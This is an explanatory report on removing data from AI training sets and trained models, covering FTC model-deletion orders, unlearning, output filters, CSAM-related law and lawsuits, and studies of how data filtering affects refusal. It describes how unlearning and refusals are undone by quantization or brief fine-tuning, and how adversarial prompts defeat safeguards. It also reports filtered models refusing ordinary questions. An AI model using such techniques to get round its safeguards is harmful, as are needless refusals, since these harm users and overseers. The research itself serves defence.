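Litigation can also force a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted conversations might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

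OpenAI had told users it would erase deleted chats within 30 days. The order overrode that promise for ChatGPT's free and paid consumer plans, its Team plan for smaller businesses, and many developers using OpenAI's models in their own products. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. OpenAI objected that keeping the chats would violate the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

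OpenAI moved the preserved conversations to separate storage and limited access to a small legal and security team. A US court order does not automatically qualify for the legal-claims exception to the European right to erasure. A European user who had deleted a conversation could therefore have had a legitimate complaint, even though OpenAI was obeying the order.

The two sides later agreed to end the general duty, and the magistrate judge approved this in October 2025. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for conversations from 26 September onwards. It still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

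A company that must keep data under a court order cannot truthfully tell a user that it has deleted everything, but it can say that it has removed the data from its products and training files and holds one restricted copy because of the order.

### Filters need something to compare with

Destroying every trace of a work would also make it harder to stop a model from reproducing it. A filter that blocks song lyrics needs the lyrics, or data derived from them, to compare with the model's output. One design splits each song into short overlapping runs of words and stores a hash of each run. The filter hashes each reply in the same way and blocks it if too many runs match. Someone needs a copy of the full text to compute the hashes, but the developer does not need it afterwards.

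The same is true of intimate images. The FTC advises platforms to consider keeping hashes of images they have removed, so that they can block re-uploads, and sharing those hashes through StopNCII.org or NCMEC. An image generator could check its output against the same hashes. This would catch a close copy of a known photograph, but not a new fake of the same person, because the new image's hash would not be on the list.

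The Anthropic settlement does not mention hashes, but it leaves room for such a filter, since the company may compute hashes from the books it scanned. For a book it has only as a pirated file, it would need to obtain another copy or get the hashes from the publisher. A list of hashes is unlikely to count as a copy if nobody can rebuild the book from it. But if each hash covers only a few words, someone could guess the words and piece overlapping guesses together into the original text. Before deleting the files, a developer facing a destruction order should therefore settle with the owner or the court which hashes it may keep.

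## What to do with a model already trained on the removed data

Removing an item from a dataset does not change models already trained on it. A developer can deal with such a model in six ways, listed from strongest to weakest.

| Option | Cost | What it assures |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model | The model's entire value | Nobody can use the copies the developer controls |
| Retrain from clean data | Most of the original training cost | The removed items had no influence on the new weights |
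| Retrain part of the model | A share of that cost, if the developer prepared for it | The same, for the part that learned from the items |
| Apply unlearning | Usually a short run of fine-tuning | For large generative models, test results but no proof |
| Block outputs | Low, but continuing | Fewer matching outputs while the filter runs |
| Withdraw the model from distribution | Very low | Fewer new downloads |

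A developer can combine these options. For example, it can run a filter while it retrains, and it normally deletes the old model afterward. All six options work less well once the developer has published the weights, because none of them affects copies on other people's computers.

### Model deletion orders

In 2019, Cambridge Analytica became the first company the FTC ordered to delete models because of how it had obtained the data. The political consultancy had collected Facebook users' data by deception. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes the order as covering "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. Later orders contain similar wording.

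| Case | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It deceived Facebook users to collect their data | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete | Photos from closed accounts, and models developed with users' photos |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | They collected children's data without parental permission | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
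| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its face recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images and any algorithms or products developed from them |
| OkCupid and Match, 2026 | OkCupid gave users' photos to an AI company, against its own privacy policy | Nothing |

The clearest example of required model deletion is the FTC's settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. According to JOLT Digest, the company used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses under another name. The settlement gave it 90 days to destroy the resulting models. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction", because earlier settlements had let companies keep technology built on wrongly obtained data.

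The Kurbo order was more of a precaution. The FTC made Kurbo and its parent company, formerly Weight Watchers, pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from the children's data. But the companies may not have had any to destroy, since *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022) points out that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data.

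In the Rite Aid case, the FTC objected mainly to how the pharmacy chain used its face recognition system, which produced thousands of false matches. Rite Aid had to delete the images and derived algorithms and tell third parties to do the same, and it may not use face recognition for surveillance for five years. Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss how deletion has widened from a remedy for wrongly obtained data to a possible remedy for many kinds of harm from AI.

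Since then the FTC has largely stopped asking for deletion. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", although it remained available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The OkCupid settlement, announced the same day, required neither deletion nor payment. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either.

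Older orders may also be at risk. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools. That order did not concern model deletion, but Inside Privacy reports that the White House plan behind the decision calls for reviewing all the agency's final orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The dating site OkCupid gave three million photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014. After OkCupid settled with the FTC, Clarifai told a member of Congress that it had deleted the photos and every model trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, and they may have had little value left after 12 years.

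### Whether deleting a model is a fair penalty

The main argument for model deletion is deterrence. *Position* (2026) argues that if a company caught taking data without permission only has to delete the source files, taking the data can be cheaper than buying a licence. The company loses files it no longer needs and keeps the model it built from them. Deleting the model also ends any continuing harm from it, which a fine does not.

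The main argument against requiring a company to delete the model is that the penalty can be far larger than the wrong. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because any fraction of unlawful data is enough to require a model's deletion. The rule applies regardless of whether the company knew about the data, the data made the model more valuable, or the model harmed anyone. By contrast, ordinary disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up its profits, requires a causal link between the wrong and the gain.

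LAION-5B shows how severe the rule could be. The suspect links that its curators removed made up only about one in 2.6 million entries. If a developer had downloaded an illegal image from even one of those links, the FTC's wording would cover every model the developer had trained on the set, even one built for an unrelated purpose such as classifying birds.

Wilf-Townsend also warns that a private plaintiff with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and extract a settlement out of proportion to the harm. No statute sets limits on the remedy, and no court had ruled on it when he wrote. He proposes that courts weigh the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and to third parties, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

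Wilf-Townsend's test would still have required Everalbum to delete its models, since the company built them from the photos at issue. It usually wouldn't require deletion of a general model whose developer had screened its data and missed a few items. The deterrence argument for deletion is strongest against a developer that knowingly trained on unlawful data, and culpability is one of the test's factors, so the test can accommodate most of what supporters of deletion want.

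### Retraining from clean data

A developer that wants to keep offering a model can train a new one without the removed items. Researchers call this the "gold standard" of removal because items left out of training cannot affect the new model's weights.

Retraining is expensive, even for a fairly small model such as Olmo 3. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the cost as often prohibitive for today's largest models. Developers can save money by handling many deletion requests in one run, but the old model stays in use while they collect the requests.

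The new dataset also has to exclude text and images that the old model generated. Developers increasingly train models on the output of earlier ones, and that output can carry traces of the removed items into the new weights. Starting from the old weights would also carry over those traces, so the developer has to start from scratch or from a copy saved before training reached the first removed item.

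Even perfect retraining does not guarantee what the model will produce. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, and the new model might still draw something that resembles him, because it can combine what it learned from other pictures. They add that removal may be necessary for illegal content such as CSAM but is still not sufficient.

### Retraining part of a model

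Sharded training makes removal cheaper by limiting how far each item's influence can spread. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues set out the best-known version in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). With 20 shards, it works like this:

1. The developer splits the training data at random into 20 parts, called shards, and records which shard holds each item.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The 20 models never exchange data or weights.
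3. To answer a query, it runs all 20 models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To remove an item, it deletes the item from its shard, discards that shard's model and trains a replacement on the remaining data.

With 20 equal shards, a single removal request takes one twentieth of the work of a full retraining. Ten requests take less than half the work if the developer handles them together, because some fall in the same shard. Each shard has a 95% chance of being unaffected by one request, and so a 0.95^10 chance, or about 60%, of being unaffected by all ten. On average, the developer must retrain 20 × (1 − 0.95^10) shards, which is about eight.

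The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Fifty requests would affect between 18 and 19 of the 20 shards. Duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since removing a picture with copies in five shards means retraining all five. The developer can avoid this by finding near-duplicates first and putting them in the same shard.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the work further by dividing each shard into slices. They train on the slices in order and save the model before adding each one. To remove an item from the seventh of ten slices, the developer goes back to the copy saved after the sixth and repeats only the last four steps. On a simple dataset of shopping records, the full method was 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything, but on a harder image classification task it was only 1.36 times as fast.

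A related design in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) averages the sub-models, and the developer removes a portion of the data by dropping its sub-model from the average. This takes effect at once, but the model also loses everything else that sub-model had learned until the developer trains a replacement.

Sharding suits classifiers better than large language models. Each sub-model sees only a twentieth of the data, so it usually learns less than one model trained on everything, and running 20 models for every reply is expensive. The developer must also choose sharding before training, so it can't help with most models already in service.

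FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets a developer remove a large block of data without retraining the whole model. Each data owner trains a module on its own data, and the developer adds these modules to a shared base model and can later leave any of them out. This would work well for a publisher that withdraws its whole archive, but it would not help remove one photograph from the data behind the base model.

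### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Exact unlearning produces the same result as retraining without the data. Because training involves chance, such as the order in which the program reads the items, this means that every possible model is as likely to result from unlearning as from retraining. Sharded training meets this standard when the baseline is retraining the same sharded system.

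Approximate unlearning, which Bogen and colleagues call inexact, allows a small difference. One common definition sets two small numbers, ε and δ, and requires that for every set S of possible models:

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely after unlearning than after retraining. Someone who examined the model would then have very little evidence about whether the developer had used unlearning or retraining.

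Proofs of this kind rest on mathematical assumptions that large generative models do not generally satisfy. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers developed nearly all of these methods for models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "cat" or "dog".

Most unlearning of language models comes with no proof that the data's influence is gone. The developer fine-tunes the model to make the unwanted text less probable, or scrambles its internal response to a topic, while training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which concerns the influence of particular training items on the weights, from suppression, which concerns what the model produces. A developer can suppress an output while the training items behind it still influence the weights.

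Researchers judge the result by checking whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether it behaves like a model that never saw the text. They also check whether it has become worse at other tasks, and whether the knowledge returns if someone modifies the model slightly.

Testing whether an unlearned model matches one that never saw the removed data normally requires retraining a model for comparison, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Maini, Feng and colleagues got around this in *TOFU* (2024) by inventing 200 authors and facts about their lives. With little compute, they could fine-tune one model on all the authors and another on all except those to be forgotten, then compare the second with an unlearned copy of the first.

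### Whether unlearning removes information

In most tests, approximate unlearning has hidden information that the model still held. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on language models that had learned news articles or Harry Potter books. Most of them reduced the models' ability to recite the text or answer questions about it, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. With the others, an outsider could still tell from the model's behaviour that it had trained on the text. The methods also damaged the models' general abilities and worked less well when the researchers made several removals in a row.

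*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that quantization, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision, can reverse unlearning. Developers often quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general ability kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization. These methods had changed the weights so slightly that rounding cancelled much of the change.

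Some tests of whether a model still holds unlearned facts may teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger designed theirs to rule this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). After unlearning a set of facts, they fine-tuned the model on some of them and tested it on others that nobody could infer from the first group. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the facts left out of the fine-tuning must still have been in the weights.

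Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning, a tiny amount of training, could undo leading unlearning methods.

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can prevent this kind of tampering, so unlearning may still reduce unwanted outputs from its model. For open-weight models, unlearning is a poor substitute for removal. In both cases, a company that has only applied approximate unlearning should not tell a regulator or a claimant that it has removed the data.

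Unlearning can also affect safeguards. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq and colleagues, 2025) reports that models made to unlearn refusals in one subject sometimes also refused less in unrelated subjects. Those experiments weakened refusals deliberately, which a developer removing personal data or a novel would not do. But Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that even fine-tuning chat models on harmless instructions made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

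Unlearning can also strengthen refusals. In *Safe Unlearning* (2024), Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a model to unlearn harmful answers, and it became much harder to trick into giving them. Whether unlearning damages refusals therefore depends on what the model unlearns and how. MUSE and TOFU measure general ability but not refusals, so a developer has to repeat its own safety tests after unlearning.

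### Why filters remain necessary

A model can learn from its prompt without any change to its weights, so it can use removed knowledge again once a user supplies it. For example, even if unlearning had removed everything a capable model knew about a board game, the model could play it after a user pasted the rules into the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024). They conclude that even exact unlearning does not control what a model can do, and that developers still need to filter its inputs and outputs.

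For some removals, it hardly matters that a user can paste the removed material back into a prompt. A user who pastes in someone's phone number already has it, so the model reveals nothing by repeating it. Pasting matters much more when the harm comes from what the model does with the material.

According to Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against xAI, a man used the company's Grok chatbot to turn an ordinary childhood photograph of his stepdaughter into about 7,000 sexually explicit images. If that is true, removing every picture of her from Grok's training data would not have protected her, because he supplied the photograph himself. Preventing this kind of misuse requires a safeguard that works when the user makes the request.

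Bogen and colleagues argue that no filter can anticipate every way people may use an output. Filters can also easily block too much, as when one blocked the name "David Mayer" in ChatGPT. Even so, a company can apply a filter within hours and keep the model in service, and a filter is useful alongside any option short of deleting the model.

### Withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B

Stanford recommended that platforms stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without safeguards, but the main copy stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway, which had published it there, removed it in August 2024, the same week that LAION released its cleaned dataset. Runway told the Associated Press that it was retiring research models it no longer maintained, and did not mention the abuse images.

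Removing the model had little practical effect because other users had already downloaded it and built many variants, and a mirror of the original soon appeared on Hugging Face. Removing it in the first days after publication, when fewer copies existed, would have achieved more.

In July 2026 the plaintiffs in the stepdaughter's case added Stability AI, which developed the Stable Diffusion models, as a defendant. Lieff Cabraser says the company trained early versions on a dataset known to contain CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, and that others then used them to build "nudify" apps. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that the plaintiffs want money and stronger guardrails.

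### When possessing the model is a crime

In the UK, some models will be illegal to keep. Sections 72 to 74 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so it covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The sections apply to England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland respectively.

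The offence was not yet in force on 25 August 2026. Anyone relying on these sections should check whether the government has since set a start date.

Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, UK law banned AI-generated abuse images but not the models that offenders had fine-tuned to make them, according to the government's factsheet on the Act. Offenders train such models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the models. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models imitating 128 named victims.

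The factsheet also says, "This offence will not criminalise AI developers." The government explains that the offence targets people who optimise a model specifically to produce this material. A general image generator has another purpose, even if some users misuse it. But the Act contains no separate exemption for developers, so their protection depends on how courts read "made or adapted for use".

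The offence depends on the model's purpose, not its training data. A generator trained on all of LAION-5B would probably fall outside it despite the illegal images in the dataset, but a generator that an offender fine-tuned for abuse would fall within it even if the offender used only lawful family photographs.

Defendants have a defence under the Act if they prove either that they received such a model unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A website that unknowingly stores such a model for a user commits no offence if it promptly removes the model or blocks access once it knows. Once the offence is in force, a hosting platform that learns it has such a model will therefore have to take it down or block access, which Stanford had only recommended for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adding output filters would not avoid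 the offence, because the crime is possessing or supplying the model.

### Doe v X Corp

A US lawsuit may test what happens when someone alleges that a developer trained a widely used model on images of their own abuse. A woman suing as Jane Doe 1 filed the case against xAI in federal court in San Jose, California, on 26 August 2026. Images of her childhood abuse have circulated online for about two decades.

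A survivor of childhood abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on abuse images, including images of her, and that Grok generated new ones. *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that she also alleges xAI used Grok's output as further training data. *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that her lawyers cite Grok's terms, which by default treat public posts on X and Grok's own output as training data. The complaint also says that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection has identified AI-generated abuse images of her.

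Those images would not by themselves prove that Grok was trained on pictures of her, because a user could have supplied one with the request. The terms are also indirect evidence, since they show what data xAI may collect, not what it used for training. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*, the suit alleges that known hashes of her images turned up in Grok deepfakes. If these are cryptographic hashes, they would point to copies of old files, because a newly generated image would have a different hash. Comparing the known hashes with xAI's records of its training files would provide better evidence, if the company kept such records.

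The plaintiff is seeking at least $150,000 per violation and the destruction of any illegal material xAI holds, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). The proposed class action could include thousands of people. If the claim about training succeeds, the court may have to decide whether "illegal material" includes Grok's weights. Courts have already disagreed on that question in copyright cases.

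SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the suit became public. As of early September 2026, the case was only days old and no court had tested the allegations. A separate suit by women over sexual deepfakes is further along. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California judge refused to pause that suit or move it to Texas. The ruling did not address what Grok had trained on.

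## How removal changes what a language model can recognise and refuse

A language model trained without harmful text usually produces less of it. The model may also become worse at recognising such text and refusing requests for it, depending mostly on what the developer removes. Models trained without toxic language were worse at recognising it. Models trained without medical text had less medical knowledge, but some learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

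All of these studies used lawful stand-ins, such as insults, medicine and biology, instead of illegal material. Their results apply only partly to abuse material.

### Filtering out toxic text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models to compare ways of choosing training data. The main models had 1.5 billion parameters. In one group of experiments, a classifier gave each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed every document above a threshold. The strictest threshold removed 39% of C4, a dataset of web pages. An "inverse" filter removed the least toxic documents instead.

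Longpre and colleagues measured how much toxic text each model produced by giving it prompts and counting the toxic continuations. They measured recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of offensive and harmless text, then testing it on new examples. They did not test refusal.

The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text and were the worst at identifying it. The inverse filter produced the best recognition of toxic text on every test. Removing all books, which contain more profanity and sex than most other sources, led to a similar trade-off, reducing toxic output by about 6% and recognition by about 1%.

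That loss of recognition is small, perhaps because fine-tuning on labelled examples made up for some of what the models had missed. The smaller dataset does not explain the loss well, because recognition improved when Longpre and colleagues instead removed low-quality pages, even when they cut more than half of the dataset.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added data instead of removing it. They kept about 20 billion tokens of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, in steps from 0% to 25%. They trained a one-billion-parameter model twice at each step.

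Recognition of toxic text improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts rose. To see what had changed inside the models, Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on texts that people had labelled toxic or harmless. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan posts than in the clean one, but a few parts of that model separated toxic from harmless text much better.

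The models trained on 4chan also wrote more toxic text until the researchers steered them. To steer a model, they found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushed the activity away from it while the model wrote. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 28.3 | 19.8 |
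| 10% 4chan posts | 49.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost less of its general ability to predict text. Strong steering brought the 4chan model's score to 2.6, but damaged that ability more than it did in the clean model. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again.

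The benefit also depended on the post-training method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, reduced toxicity to 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the model with 10% 4chan posts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were nearly equal, at 39.3 and 37.6.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing refusal when they attacked the models with prompts that a program had optimised to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, at least 80% of the attacks succeeded on both models. With strong steering, 46% succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. This difference of 15 prompts out of 200 could be due to chance.

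### Why more examples might make a concept clearer

Li and colleagues attribute their results to how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal space has dimensions, so concepts must share dimensions. A concept that is rare in the training data may end up mixed with unrelated ones.

They measure this mixing as entanglement. Suppose each concept i corresponds to a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the model's internal space. The entanglement of the concept is its largest overlap with any other concept:

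Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them.

For example, three concepts are evenly spaced in two dimensions if their lines are 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 10 degrees apart, their concepts have an entanglement of 0.98, while the third can be nearly independent, at 0.09. Steering the model away from one of the close pair would push it almost as far from the other. If toxicity were entangled with informal speech, making the model less toxic would also make it less able to chat.

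Some entanglement is unavoidable when there are more concepts than dimensions. For N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). Li and colleagues tested the idea on a toy model with 12 artificial concepts in four dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43. The concepts they made rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. Adding examples lowered their entanglement towards the average of the others, about 0.8.

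The researchers calculated entanglement only in the toy model. In the billion-parameter models they measured probe accuracy, and those results are consistent with the explanation but do not confirm it. Those models trained on less than 0.5% as much text as Olmo 3, and on a source where abuse was far more concentrated than in a normal web crawl. The experiment covers only one kind of harm, so it does not show that the 10% figure applies to other models.

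### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Removing facts worked better than removing toxic language. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that might help someone develop a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models safely with questions about related knowledge that is not itself dangerous.

The strong filter removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A weaker version ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those classified as harmless. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

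The filtered models did no better than guessing on the stricter form of the test, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers. They showed no apparent loss of general ability outside biology.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly weakened those safeguards.

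Filtering did not stop the models from using information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each question with its summary. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented this. But no combination of the two methods worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the summary.

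*DETER* (2026) gives reason for caution about how well filtered models resist retraining. In experiments with medical text and models of up to about one billion parameters, training a filtered model on 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, brought it back to the level of an unfiltered one.

*DETER* measured how well the model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. A model may get better at predicting text by picking up the vocabulary and style before it learns many facts, so the O'Brien result is better evidence that filtering keeps precise knowledge out, but only against someone who cannot easily obtain good text on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues note that the question sets and source documents they borrowed for their tests had cost more than $200,000 to make.

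The experiment shows little about recognition or refusal. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, so the models had not learned to refuse anything.

### Whether a filtered model can learn to refuse

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested all three abilities. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while retaining knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

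Rathi and Radford compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens. Suppose a news story about a footballer has one sentence about knee surgery. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole story, but a token filter can take out only the medical words. They filtered tokens in two ways. In "removal", they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder. In "masking", they left the tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, much as Wang and colleagues had done with toxic Reddit discussions.

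Removing tokens reduced medical ability by far the most. An unfiltered model needed one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models.

The filtered models could still recognise medical content. Probes on these models separated medical from non-medical tokens only slightly less well than probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

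Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, and tested them on new questions:

- The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.
- The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, and also answered ordinary ones.
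- The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Deleting whole documents therefore made refusal harder to control, even though it removed less medical ability than deleting tokens.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the model trained with token removal had learned to separate words it had seen in training from words it had not. This is an easy way to recognise medical text, but it gives little help in telling medical topics apart. The filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, because both were unfamiliar.

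A model with this weakness could refuse a whole subject but not distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones within it. That might be acceptable when the subject is weapons research. It would be a serious fault in a model that should refuse to write abusive text but help a survivor describe what happened or a teacher plan a lesson on consent.

A model can also judge a request correctly for the wrong reason, and a test that counts only correct labels or refusals would not detect this. In some of the tests in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a model had to explain why a request was harmful. When the request was for a message encouraging suicide, it cited a typing error, and when the request was about attacking computer networks, it cited the cost of the equipment.

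### Rewriting or labelling harmful text

Developers can also change harmful text instead of deleting it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared several ways of doing this in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the milder harmful pages with an explanation of the risks. For example, a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into lessons about why the request was wrong.

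All the models then had the same kind of safety training and refused nearly all harmful requests afterwards. Differences appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
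| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added and used to guide the output | 8.4% |

Deleting harmful text made the refusals less durable, and explaining it had the opposite effect. Some of the gain from explaining probably came from the model practising refusals rather than understanding the harm, since the dialogues show it how to refuse.

Warning tags mark harmful passages instead of rewriting them. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token into these passages so that the model learned to predict it there. When the model writes, it generates several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag. This method needs the original harmful passages in the training data. It worked much better when the tags were present from pretraining. With tags added only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

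The same research group later varied when this training began (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). With ordinary text generation, models trained only on safe text were the least safe straight after pretraining. The safest had trained on safe text for the first 20% to 60% of pretraining and on the rewritten material and refusals after that. But the models that had this material from the start were best at recognising harmful text, as measured by probes that separated it from safe text.

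Other teams have also found that adding guidance works better than deletion. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They kept the harmful documents and inserted comments, averaging 53 tokens, in which an assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of values. They added comments to an equal amount of harmless text so the assistant would not appear only beside harmful material.

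The models trained with comments were harder to trick into giving harmful answers than both an unfiltered and a filtered model. The filtered model still received the harmful documents as input during training but was not trained to predict them, so the experiment does not test complete removal.

For this kind of resistance, Minder and colleagues found that comments added only in the last stage of pretraining worked at least as well as comments added throughout. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that replacing the last 500 million tokens of ordinary web text with text about safety made refusals erode less during later training. On one set of unsafe requests, the measure of erosion fell from 51.2 to 35.7. A developer may therefore be able to add this material without rebuilding the whole dataset.

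Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, go furthest in keeping harmful content. They took pretrained models and trained them further on hazardous biology, with a special token before each hazardous sentence. They then trained the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse the same questions when it was absent, as it is for users.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way refused 87.9% of hazardous questions and 30.1% of harmless questions about viruses. Ordinary refusal training led to higher refusal rates for both, 94.7% and 48.2%. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.54).

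This is the most direct evidence that knowing the harmful answer helps a model decide when to refuse. It is the least useful for illegal material, because the developer would have to keep that material and train the model to produce it. The method also assumes the developer keeps the weights private, so it does not suit open-weight models.

### Why the results differ

The studies removed different things and often tested different abilities.

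| Study | Change to the training data | Producing | Recognising | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Toxic text removed | Less toxic text | Worse | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Toxic text added | More toxic text, but less after steering | Better | Little clear difference |
| Maini and colleagues | All but the safest text removed | Not tested separately | Not tested | Less durable |
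| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology removed | Far less knowledge | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical text removed | Far less knowledge | Nearly as good for the whole subject, poor within it | Better with token removal, worse with document filtering |

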